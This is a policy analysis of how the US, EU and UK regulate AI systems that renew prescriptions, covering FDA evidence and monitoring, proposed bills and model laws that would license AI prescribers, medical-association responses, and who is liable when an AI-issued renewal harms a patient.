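A company may update a language model several times a year, and the model's supplier may change it without warning. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that a study done before launch covers only one version of the software and one group of test patients, months before anyone uses it. It also argues that such studies can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything. It wants the FDA to ask for less evidence before launch and more monitoring afterwards, such as rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Innolitics would presumably gain from faster approvals, but the FDA has also asked in the discussion paper whether it should shift from evidence before launch to monitoring afterwards.

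The complaint about speed is only partly fair, because companies can already ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, the FDA also cleared a "predetermined change control plan", so changes consistent with that plan don't need a new submission. A company that wanted to move its AI from low-risk to higher-risk drugs might still need one.

Whether monitoring can replace earlier testing depends on the kind of monitoring. In a hypothetical case, an AI renews 20,000 prescriptions a month, and an update raises its rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, adding 20 serious errors a month. If doctors audit 5% of the renewals, they can expect to see about two serious errors a month instead of one, an increase they couldn't distinguish from chance.

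A nightly test would do much better. If the company reran 5,000 deliberately difficult cases each night and failures rose from 100 to 200, it would know the next morning. It could also run the test before releasing its own updates, so that no patient was exposed to a worse version. But the test would catch only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to include.

So the trade makes sense for acne creams and antihistamines, where an error does little damage before the company finds and fixes it, but not for apixaban or for drugs such as lisinopril whose harms may go unnoticed at home.

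### The European Union and the United Kingdom

A doctor's approval doesn't exempt software from the EU's Medical Device Regulation in the same way. Software that provides information for decisions about an individual patient's treatment normally belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, whether or not a doctor makes the final decision. It belongs to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent certifier has to assess software in class IIa or above, and the EU AI Act then classes it as "high-risk".

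Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
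- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar

The organisation that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is more specific than anything in the FDA's four criteria, but it doesn't require a human to approve each decision. (The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.) A company could therefore argue that a sampling audit and a stop button are proportionate for low-risk renewals. However, a stop button can only prevent further bad renewals, and a patient may already have taken the medicine from an earlier one.

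These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments to the Act postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still provide evidence of safety and performance under device law, but the human oversight requirements listed in Article 14 do not apply.

Neither law gives software the right to prescribe. Each EU country decides who may prescribe, and EU rules on recognising prescriptions across borders define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession.

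The UK has a similar division. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allow pharmacies to supply prescription-only medicines when an "appropriate practitioner" has prescribed them. The term covers doctors and dentists, along with nurses, pharmacists and some other professionals who have qualified to prescribe. It doesn't cover software, so an AI could draft a prescription, but a qualified person would have to issue it.

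The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the software as a device. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work out together what evidence an AI device should need. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The Airlock is a sandbox like Utah's, but a device regulator runs it, and it doesn't change who may prescribe.

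### What falls between a product and a practitioner

Device approval and licensing protect patients in different ways. The FDA considers whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, usually before the product goes on sale. A medical board checks a person's education and exams before they start practicing, and it can investigate any decision they make for the rest of their career.

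An AI that prescribes needs both kinds of check, and the FDA's discussion paper partly combines them. Its competency tests resemble the exams and supervised practice that doctors go through, and its proposals for monitoring resemble continuing assessment. But these would still mostly measure how the AI performs on average, and current rules don't require the record of each decision that LaRocco and colleagues want. If the man on lisinopril ends up in hospital, a board can ask his doctor what they knew and why they renewed the drug. If an AI renewed it, he can get an answer only if the company kept a good record and has to hand it over.

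The conditions in which the AI is used could also fall outside both regulators' control. The FDA would test the product as its maker intends to deploy it, but a telehealth company that rented the product might give each reviewing doctor 800 cases a day. A medical board could do little about that company. Somebody must also decide how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, and whether the AI must obtain blood results.

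Utah's contract covers some of these matters, but only for a few named companies and a limited time. A cleared prescribing AI sold nationwide would need similar conditions in every state, and someone would have to enforce them. The FDA could attach some of them to the clearance, such as a list of permitted drugs or a requirement for recent blood results. Limits on doctors' caseloads would fit better in state law, because they concern how people work and should apply whichever product a company uses.

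## Bills to license AI as a prescriber, and the medical profession's response

Two American proposals would give AI the legal authority to prescribe. A bill in Congress would count some FDA-authorised AI systems as practitioners, and a model law for state legislatures would license the companies that run such systems. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Doctors' organisations oppose giving an AI a medical licence, although the American Medical Association accepts that an AI could qualify for permission to do specific clinical tasks.

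### The Healthy Technology Act

Federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a prescription drug, and Gerke interprets this to mean a licensed human. H.R. 238, U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would extend the term to AI and machine learning technology. According to PolicySoup's summary, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an AI would qualify only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

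An AI can meet the bill's FDA condition through several routes, some of which require much less evidence than others. Full premarket approval usually takes clinical trials. Under section 510(k), a maker can get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product that it believes may be effective. The agency would have to decide how much evidence a prescribing AI needs, and so far it has only published a discussion paper on the subject.

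Doctronic would gain little from the bill today. It has not announced any FDA authorisation, and it operates in Utah under a contract that relaxes state rules. That contract may not count as a statute authorising an AI to prescribe. The bill's new definition would also apply only to the part of the law on prescription drugs. Separate rules would still require an "individual practitioner" to prescribe controlled substances such as Adderall, so an AI could not prescribe them by itself.

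The bill leaves the rest to the states, including insurance, review by doctors, and who is responsible for a bad prescription. This makes some sense, since the FDA already judges products and the states already decide who may practise. But a state could meet its half of the test with a single sentence, and a prescribing AI there could have far less supervision than those in Utah's pilots.

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. According to the Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs* (2025), it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It was still there in July 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse.

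### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, wants states to license companies instead. It published the first version of its model law, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill*, in January 2026. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced early versions that year, but neither state passed one, according to the physician Azra Bihorac's essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The Institute published version 2.0, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, on 17 August 2026 and version 2.1, which keeps the same core mechanism, on 25 September.

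The revisions made the act stricter in some respects but loosened its definition of "advisory" AI. In the Iowa Legislature's bill, AI counted as advisory if the clinician or user was expected to review its suggestions "for each patient encounter". Under version 2.0, they need only be expected "to determine how to proceed". The definition matters because companies need no licence to give advice about chronic conditions.

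Version 2.0 ties the type of licence to how independently the AI acts and how urgent the patient's condition is. High blood pressure is a chronic condition, so a company whose AI only suggests a lisinopril renewal to a doctor needs no licence. The company needs a "supervised autonomous" licence if the AI renews the drug under a clinician's supervision, and a "fully autonomous" licence if no human has to supervise each case. With either licence, the AI may order any prescription drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

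Supervision requires less of the clinician here than in the first phase of Utah's pilots. The clinician only has to remain able to intervene, so the AI could act first and the clinician could check afterwards. Auditing only a sample of the AI's decisions might be enough.

Each new company normally starts with a two-year provisional licence. During that time, the director of the state's licensing division may limit where the company works, how many patients it takes and which conditions it treats. The director may also require doctors to confirm a set number of the company's decisions. A state could therefore copy Utah's three phases but would not have to.

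To get a full licence, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The director publishes the benchmarks, which may include test cases, error rates, calibration, results for different patient groups, and outcomes in real care. A company that has clearly met the benchmarks can apply to graduate early. Once it has a full licence, the company must report its AI's performance every year, and the director can suspend the licence if safety gets worse.

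An exception for "high-need" patients weakens the limits on provisional licences. The company may treat any consenting patient whom a doctor certifies as high-need, regardless of caps on location or patient numbers. This includes people who live in an area short of health professionals, have several chronic conditions, or can't see a suitable clinician soon enough. These patients have the most to gain from easier access, but they are also more likely to have failing kidneys or take medicines that interact badly. The director could still restrict which drugs the AI handles or require doctors to review its decisions.

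The act also gives the director 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide on it, or 120 if the company's plans for collecting data need a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once its representative swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. This automatic licence lasts at most 90 days and ends sooner if the director reaches a decision.

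The act may well return in 2027. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of state legislators, has posted it as a draft that its members can vote to adopt (ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*). Nonalgorithmic also cites reporting that lobbyists are organising campaigns in several states.

### The supporters' case

The Cicero Institute points out that rural hospitals are closing and specialists are scarce, so some people can't get care. It calls these "present harms, not hypothetical ones" and argues that if an AI is safe, every month of delay leaves those patients without help. It also argues that people will use AI for their health whatever legislators do, so the choice is between a licensed, insured service and consumer apps that nobody oversees.

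This argument is strong for medical advice, which anyone can already get from a chatbot, but weaker for prescriptions, because pharmacies don't fill orders from unlicensed apps. If the man on lisinopril can't reach his doctor, he will probably use a telehealth company or go without his tablets. But existing telehealth doesn't always set a high standard. Done's prescribers kept authorising Adderall for people who had died, which a simple automated check could have prevented.

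A shorter Cicero Institute document, also titled *The AI Clinical Services Act*, predicts that competition from AI will lower the cost of care. By default, the act would pay companies for results or give them a fixed sum per patient, so they would have little reason to order needless tests. But a fixed sum also rewards a company for spending less on each patient. Because handing a case to a doctor costs money, the company would have an incentive to escalate too rarely, the same incentive that Doctronic's $4 fee may create.

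The act's strongest provisions are the duties it assigns. When an AI treats a patient who reasonably relies on it, the company owes that patient a professional duty and must meet the standard of care. The company must carry malpractice insurance, with suggested limits of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, and post a bond of at least $50,000. It also needs a closure plan that includes transferring patients' data within 72 hours. It may not show advertisements during a consultation or steer patients to an affiliated pharmacy unless this benefits them. The act would give patients one licensed company to complain about, whereas Medvi customers had to work out which of several firms was responsible.

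Supporters can also argue that an AI is easier to examine than a doctor. A regulator could test it on 5,000 difficult cases every year and compare the results, but no doctor would sit an exam that long. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI), compares clinicians' licences with a proposed licence for AI. The AI would take updated tests every year. Committees at each health system would decide which tasks it could do there, and could switch it off if its results fell below a threshold. Cicero's act has annual reports but no such local check.

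### Can a company stand in for a doctor?

Nonalgorithmic objects that a medical licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask for an explanation, while this licence binds a company and leaves the decision to software. A doctor also has a conscience and could lose their career. Some of Done's clinicians lost their jobs for refusing to go along with its prescribing practices, but software that a company tunes to approve more renewals will approve them.

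Defenders of the act could reply that conscience did not stop the clinicians who signed a prescription every 30 seconds. They could add that a company can no longer treat anyone in the state if its licence is revoked, and that a hard stop works the same way at the end of a long day as at the beginning. But unlike a doctor's conscience, a hard stop is something the company can remove with a software update.

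The owners also risk less than a doctor does. The act requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10% of the company, but it doesn't expressly bar the owners of a company that has lost its licence from starting another. A legislature should add an express ban, which would be easy to do.

The act requires a company whose AI can prescribe to name a medical director, a licensed doctor who oversees its safety rules and escalation. Holding that title doesn't by itself make the doctor liable for the AI's decisions, so Bihorac describes the doctor as shielded. This slightly overstates the protection, since a patient could presumably still sue a medical director who had supervised carelessly. The larger problem is that serving as medical director doesn't count as practising medicine on individual patients. A medical board might therefore struggle to discipline a director who let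 an AI handle apixaban without asking about bleeding.

### The 90-day default and the two-thirds rule

The automatic licence is meant to stop a regulator from blocking a company by never deciding. But 90 days is long enough to do harm, since a company that renewed 20,000 prescriptions a year would renew almost 5,000 in that time. The director sets the limits on a provisional licence, so a licence that takes effect because the director did nothing would presumably have no limits at first.

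The default would also take effect most often when the regulator was overloaded. Utah's slides for its medical board mention about 40 new pilot proposals. If 40 complete applications arrived at once, the state would have to decide one every two or three days to meet the deadline. A better default would be an automatic licence that required a doctor to approve every prescription until the director decided. The company could then start work without its patients losing protection because of the state's delay.

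After that, tightening the rules would be harder than loosening them. The governor appoints a nine-member advisory board: four health professionals, four experts in fields such as AI or patient safety, and one member of the public. Six members must approve any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts AI providers or makes it harder for them to enter the market, so four could block a stricter pass mark. The act requires no such majority to relax a rule. To adopt a restriction, the director must also show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy.

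The Institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. This concern is fair, because professional boards do sometimes protect their members' incomes. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the two-thirds rule, the act's cap on damages and its insurance provisions serve AI companies' economic interests just as plainly.

The act also presumes that AI services are lawful unless somebody identifies "a specific, data-backed safety risk". A new AI has very little data, and small samples seldom reveal rare errors. For the first months, the presumption would therefore favour the company mainly because little was known about the AI's safety.

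### What would count as misconduct?

Suppose doctors make 20 dangerous errors in every 10,000 renewals and a licensed AI makes 10. The AI is safer on average, but 10 patients have still received a dangerous prescription. The act lets the director punish a company that fails to meet the standard of care, and requires the director to judge the AI against benchmarks. It doesn't specify how the director should treat those 10 errors if the AI passes its benchmarks.

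Medical boards have a similar problem when a good doctor makes a bad mistake, but they can ask the doctor what happened. To allow something comparable for AI, the act requires companies to keep an unalterable copy of each version for two years so that investigators can rerun a decision. But this duty excludes components that the company can't access, and the act gives general-purpose language models as an example. A company that rents such a model would not have to preserve it, even though it was probably the part of the system that mattered most to the decision.

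Suspending a company is also more disruptive than suspending a doctor. A board that suspends a family doctor interrupts care for perhaps 2,000 people. Medvi had 250,000 customers at the end of 2025, and a regulator might hesitate to stop all prescriptions at once from a company with that many patients. The director could fine the company or restrict its licence instead, and the plan for closing down would make a revocation less disruptive. Scale also has an advantage, because one correction to the AI can protect every later patient.

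The Cicero Institute summary says the medical board would check safety data before a company got full access. Under version 2.0, the licensing director does this with advice from the new board, and other licensing boards may not restrict the lawful use of a licensed AI provider. A medical board could still investigate a doctor's independent misconduct. Utah's board, which had little power, tried to press for a pause, but a medical board under version 2.0 could not do so with any legal force.

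### The response from doctors and medical boards

Some doctors wanted to rule out independent licences for AI by law. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to a section of the American Medical Association (AMA) in March 2026, cited Doctronic, H.R. 238 and Cicero's bill. It called on the AMA to write model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling AI "providers" to get independent licences. This was only a proposal, and it targeted the wrong organisation. The FSMB is an association of boards and does not issue licences, and Cicero's bill would bypass the boards altogether.

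The AMA itself has taken a more flexible position. Its governance framework of 13 October covers agentic AI that takes over clinical functions. According to Nonalgorithmic, the framework's principle is that an AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it only by continuing to perform well. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines it as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and distinguishes this from a licence to practise medicine. A brief on 29 October proposed dividing liability according to what each party could know and control.

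In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI can't be a licensed physician and explained it in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. In its press release, the AMA distinguishes between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine.

The policy and the framework are compatible. A state could follow both by letting an AI renew lisinopril after it had proved reliable at that task, without calling it a doctor or giving it a doctor's general authority to prescribe. But a tool becomes hard to distinguish from a practitioner once no human approves the renewal. An AI that decides alone whether the man should stay on his medicine is doing what his doctor did, whatever the state calls the permission.

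The AMA's members could lose work to such systems, so they have an interest in a strict rule. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong. Doctors have seen how a routine renewal can go wrong, and the AMA's demand for evidence before these systems are given authority would be sensible whoever made it.

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) dealt mainly with doctors who use AI and left oversight of the AI itself to others. That approach works when a doctor reads an AI's suggestion and decides, but it gives state medical boards little to do when no doctor decides. In May 2026, FSMB asked a new workgroup to examine this gap, including direct-to-consumer services, state sandboxes, patients' consent, and the standard of care that should apply to an AI tool (*Federation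 of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

In December, the FSMB recommended holding AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, to the same standards as doctors (Landi, 8 December 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The recommendations have no force unless state boards adopt them. Even then, the boards would probably need new laws to hold an AI company to those standards. Cicero's act would do the opposite, giving one director exclusive authority over those companies.

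"Doctor-level" could also mean either that an AI must match a doctor's accuracy, as Cicero's benchmark requires, or that it needs the equivalent of a doctor's training, exams and supervised practice, followed by investigation of individual decisions. The second standard is much more demanding, and it would protect patients better because average accuracy can hide a dangerous pattern in a small group of patients.

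In July, Public Citizen and its allies had asked for a firmer response, urging FSMB in a letter to get state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until their legality, safety and accountability had been reviewed further. A pause makes sense for renewals that no doctor approves, since the federal legal questions are open and the evidence is thin. It makes less sense for prior review, in which doctors approve every order, because a pilot of that kind is one of the safer ways to get the evidence the groups asked for.

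### A person, a product or a company

Each side wants to attach the permission to prescribe to something different:

| Approach | What gets permission | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Current licensing | A person | Education, exams and supervised training |
| H.R. 238 | An AI product | Whatever its route through the FDA requires |
| Cicero's model act | A company | Performance at least equal to a reasonably prudent clinician's |
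| AMA framework | An AI system, for a defined clinical function | Evidence first, then continued good performance |

Who or what holds the permission to prescribe affects what happens after a mistake. A board can question a doctor about a single prescription renewal. If the permission belongs to a product, the FDA can have the product corrected or taken off the market, but it doesn't normally judge whether one patient got proper care. If the permission belongs to a company, a state can demand its records and punish it, as long as the records show what information the AI had.

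Licensing a product could let one strong review serve the whole country. Bressman warned in a discussion published by Penn LDI that federal inaction was producing a patchwork of state policies. Another participant, Bergman, proposed a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight that would certify autonomous AI against a performance standard and charge developers for the work. Under Cicero's act, by contrast, a company licensed in one state could usually get a licence in another without repeating the provisional period. The second state could refuse if the first state's rules were materially less protective, but it would have to make that case for each company.

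The Cicero Institute wants to avoid product review by having the state license a clinical practice instead. Its *Unleashing Clinical AI* tells startups that they could then operate without waiting years for federal device clearance. But a state can't decide what counts as a device under federal law, and version 2.0 acknowledges that it doesn't authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits.

Version 2.0 compares AI services to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate such tests as devices, which gives the Institute some support. Software is a harder case for the Institute, because Congress wrote specific rules for medical software in 2016 and exempted only some of it. Under H.R. 238, a company with a state licence but no FDA authorisation would fail the bill's second condition,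 so its AI still would not count as a practitioner.

Licensing the company is still useful, because product review can miss the company's decisions, such as how many cases each doctor reviews. States could license the company and also require FDA testing of the product. They could grant permission one group of drugs at a time, which would be close to the AMA's "defined clinical capacity". They could also give the medical director the power to stop the AI and personal responsibility for using that power.

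The choice between treating AI as a person, a product or a company is partly a false one, because the approaches can be combined. Combining them doesn't settle whether a human must be answerable for each prescription. Cicero's fully autonomous licence doesn't require this, which seems acceptable for vitamin E but not for apixaban, at least until there is much better evidence.

### How much evidence should earn autonomy

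The AMA wants AI to earn its authority with evidence, and Cicero's act similarly requires a company to prove itself before it gets a full licence. They differ over what the AI may do in the meantime and who bears the burden of proof. Under the act, an AI could start treating patients without prior review, and a regulator who wanted a stricter general rule would have to show the danger. The AMA's principle would put the burden on the company from the beginning.

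The two-year provisional period could be long enough to gather substantial evidence about an AI's safety. Suppose careful doctors make a serious error in 1 renewal in 1,000, and the AI is exactly as good. If evaluators checked 10,000 of its renewals, the company would have about an 80% chance of showing, at the usual level of confidence, that the AI's error rate was less than double the doctors'. A company that renewed 20,000 prescriptions a year would have 40,000 by the end of the period, so evaluators would have to check a quarter of them. Checking 10,000 is feasible, though it is far more than the 100 to 1,250 cases that doctors review in full in Utah's pilots.

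The act doesn't require a test of that size, and the calculation assumes that the evaluators find every error. If they found only half, an AI that made twice as many serious errors as doctors would appear just as good. The act allows the director to look at real patients' outcomes, but it should require this. Someone other than the company should check them. Bihorac likewise wants independent measurement on patients like those who will use the service, with the results made public.

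Someone also has to choose which human prescribers to compare the AI with and measure how well they do. Utah's Office compared Doctronic with a doctor who clears a colleague's queue of renewals with little individual review. The medical board had in mind a doctor who considers the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. An AI could easily match the first doctor and fall well short of the second. "Reasonably prudent" suggests a standard closer to the second, but under Cicero's act the director would have to write that into the benchmark, and four members of the advisory board could block it.

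## Who is liable when an AI-issued prescription causes harm

No court seems to have ruled on harm from a prescription that an AI agent issued. Lawyers would have to argue such a case from rules written for doctors, employers and manufacturers, and liability would depend on how much of the decision a doctor had made.

The man on lisinopril can serve as a test case. Last month his family doctor ordered a blood test, which showed that his kidneys were failing and his potassium was rising, but the laboratory sent the result to an inbox that nobody opened. When his prescription ran out, he asked an AI agent for a renewal. The agent asked whether he had taken the blood test his medicine requires, and he truthfully said yes. Like Doctronic's AI under its original contract, the agent did not have to see the result, and it renewed the lisinopril for 90 days. Three weeks later his potassium was high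 enough to disturb his heartbeat, and he went into hospital. Suppose the harm comes to $100,000.

### What the patient has to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The man would have to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, that this caused his injury, and what losses he suffered as a result. He would usually need a medical expert to explain what that standard required.

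Causation could be the hardest part. His kidneys were already failing, so he can claim only for the harm that the extra weeks of lisinopril did. He also has to show that proper care would probably have prevented it. If a careful doctor would have asked for the result but had only a 40% chance of getting it in time, he would lose in many states, because the harm would probably have happened anyway. (Some states compensate patients for a lost chance.)

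In Utah, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury assigned 45% of the fault to the family doctor, 35% to the AI company and 20% to the doctor who approved the renewal, and the company had gone out of business, the man would lose the company's $35,000 share. If he had hidden an earlier warning about his kidneys, the jury could assign some of the fault to him too, and he would get nothing if his share reached half.

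### Three defendants whose position hardly changes

The family doctor is the easiest defendant to sue, because doctors are normally responsible for following up the tests they order, and the unread result is simple to prove. The doctor might argue that an AI agent had taken over the prescription. This defence has some merit, because a renewal request often prompts a doctor to check the latest results, and the family doctor lost that prompt when the request went to the agent. But losing the prompt doesn't excuse ignoring the inbox for weeks.

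The claim against the pharmacy is weak because the dose was normal and the pharmacist had no blood results. In *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), the Utah Supreme Court let a patient sue a pharmacy that had allegedly kept supplying a diet drug after its withdrawal from the market, but a pharmacist can check whether a drug has been withdrawn without knowing anything about the patient. Doctronic has to mark its orders as coming from an AI, so a lawyer could argue that the pharmacist should have checked the order more carefully, though it isn't clear what the pharmacist would have checked.

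The state of Utah chooses the safeguards but would pay almost nothing if they proved too weak. Its Governmental Immunity Act protects it from most claims that arise from granting a licence, approval or similar authorisation. Doctronic also agreed, in its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, to hold the Office and the licensing division harmless from claims arising from the pilot.

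That leaves the prescriber of record and the company, whose positions depend heavily on the form of review:

| | Prescriber of record | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Malpractice, for approving without the result | Liable for its employed doctor; negligent design of the process |
| Retrospective review | Malpractice, if a timely check would have prevented the harm | Negligence in issuing the order; product defect |
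| Sampling audit | Negligent supervision, or a careless protocol | Negligence and product defect, often with no doctor's error to rely on |

### If a doctor approved the renewal first

A doctor who approves a prescription for a particular patient generally owes that patient a duty of care, even if they never meet. The man would say that a prudent doctor asks what the test found before renewing lisinopril for a patient who says only "I had the test."

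The doctor could fairly reply that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record, as the Office has argued, and that Doctronic's own reviewers disagreed about whether a missing laboratory result mattered. Each side could put those disagreements before a jury. The man's case would be much stronger if the software's log showed that the doctor had spent eight seconds on his file.

If the doctor was negligent, the company is probably liable too, as employers are for their employees' negligence. This helps the patient because the company usually has more money than the doctor, but the rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that each company in the renewal pilots employs the doctor named on the prescriptions, but Doctronic's contract refers to providers "employed or contracted" by the company. At a business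 like Medvi, whose prescribers work at outside firms, the case could depend on whether the doctor counts as an employee or a contractor.

The man could also sue the company for its own negligence. Seeing that the agent asked the wrong question doesn't require understanding language models. The company could have required the potassium result for this drug, as the Office later proposed for the diuretic chlorthalidone.

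### If a doctor checked it afterwards

If the agent sends the order on Monday and a doctor reviews it later, the doctor can't have caused the order, so the claim must be that they failed to stop the tablets in time. If they read the file on Thursday and saw no problem, the case against them is much like the case against a doctor who reviews an order before it is sent, because the man still had more than two weeks before the emergency. If they weren't due to read it until the fourth week, they did nothing that hurt him.

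Doctronic's contract sets no deadline for this review, so a slow schedule would protect the doctor and harm the patient. The man could argue that the company was negligent in planning a review that came too late to help. That claim concerns how the company organises its work rather than any doctor's judgement.

The patient would also find it harder to make the company pay for a mistake that was not its own. An employer is liable for its employees' mistakes, but an AI agent is software, so the patient has to show that the company or its product was at fault. Courts may have little patience with a company that tries to exploit this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong statements about fares, and ordered the airline to pay. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert,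 who studies digital information and algorithms at the University of California, Davis, says American courts are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do.

### If doctors checked only a sample

In the last phase, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month, so there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor reviewed this man's renewal. If one did, it may have been after he was in hospital.

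The patient's prescription still carried a doctor's name because, in the Office's view, doctors approve such renewals through the protocol they set for the AI. In this phase, doctors control renewals almost entirely through that protocol, so the patient's best claim against the doctor is that the protocol was careless. It let the AI renew lisinopril without a potassium result, which a prudent doctor might not have allowed. The patient could also claim negligent supervision if earlier sampled renewals had shown the same problem and the doctor had ignored it.

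If the protocol was reasonable and the samples were clean, the doctor has probably done nothing wrong, since being named on a label is not negligence. The licensing division has also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The Office describes this arrangement as "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but it is hard to see what the doctor would be accountable for in such a case, since a court might find no negligence and the division would take no action.

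Holding the doctor liable for all the harm would solve that problem, but unfairly. Suppose the agent renews 20,000 prescriptions a year and 1 in 1,000 causes $100,000 of harm, for a total of $2 million. A doctor who checks 5% of the renewals at five minutes each works about 83 hours a year and expects to see one of the 20 harmful cases. A sensible doctor would not accept that risk for two weeks' pay. They would refuse, or insist that the company cover them, in which case the company would be paying for the harm.

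A doctor who reviews a sample of an AI agent's prescriptions can fairly answer for the protocol they approved, the cases they saw and what they did about any errors they found. The company should be liable for the rest. There is a reasonable argument for holding the doctor responsible for more, since a doctor who supervises a nurse practitioner may also read only some of the charts, and senior doctors sign for work they haven't watched. But a nurse practitioner is a second professional with training, a licence and usually their own insurance, whom the patient can sue. There is no such person when an AI agent prescribes.

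### How much Utah's terms protect the patient

Utah has tried to make sure that harmed patients can be compensated. According to the Office's FAQ, each company must either have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks or self-insure before it enrols a patient. It may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service, and patients keep all their usual legal remedies.

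The insurance rule is the most useful of these, because an ordinary malpractice policy may cover a doctor's mistakes and exclude a machine's. But the FAQ gives no minimum amount, and self-insurance can mean little more than a company's promise to pay. One bad update could injure many patients at once. If it put 100 people in hospital at $100,000 each, the $10 million bill could bankrupt a young company. The Cicero Institute's model act does suggest coverage amounts, although its $3 million total would pay for only 30 such patients.

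The ban on disclaimers leaves some room for interpretation. A company can't refuse all responsibility for malpractice, as Doctronic's terms once did. It might still be able to exclude liability for harm caused by a patient's inaccurate answers, or require patients to use private arbitration. Arbitration can compensate a patient, but it creates no public precedent, which would be a loss in a field with no decided cases.

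The agreement keeps existing remedies, but their value to the man is limited because it leaves open whether the company owes him a doctor's duty of care. Cicero's act would settle this by placing a professional duty on the company itself, and Utah could put the same wording in its contracts.

### Suing over the software as a product

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This rule would greatly help a patient harmed by an AI-issued prescription, but American courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods, and they disagree about software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide in that case whether product liability law covers the chatbot.

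Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, in comments reported by Medical Brief, said patients who sue may struggle to learn how the product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, and prove that the AI caused the bad outcome. He said the defendants may also blame one another.

How serious these obstacles are depends on the kind of error. In this man's case, the alternative design is easy to describe: the agent would not renew a prescription without a potassium result. If the agent had received the result and misread it, he would need to know which version of the model was running, what information it had, and perhaps how often it made that mistake with other patients. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and make the logs available for review, which is what he would want. But it doesn't promise to show them to patients, and the contract exempts the AI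 from the duty to give patients their medical records, so he would probably have to sue before he could find out whether he had a good case.

Utah law adds another obstacle by presuming that a product has no defects if it meets government standards for its industry, unless the patient proves otherwise. The company might argue that its contract with the state sets such a standard. Federal approval could protect the company even more. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the design of devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. The easier 510(k) route generally gives no such protection. The most demanding review would therefore make the product safer but leave injured patients fewer ways to sue.

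### Decided cases about medical software

The closest court decision concerns older software. Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old from Alabama, wanted a heart check in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. A clinic gave him tests under a programme it licensed from HeartWise. HeartWise staff entered the measurements into the company's software, which labelled each one normal or abnormal, and no independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner in effect gave him a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

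Sampson's widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. It revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors on procedural grounds, because nobody had properly put those claims to the lower court. It also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its programme. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

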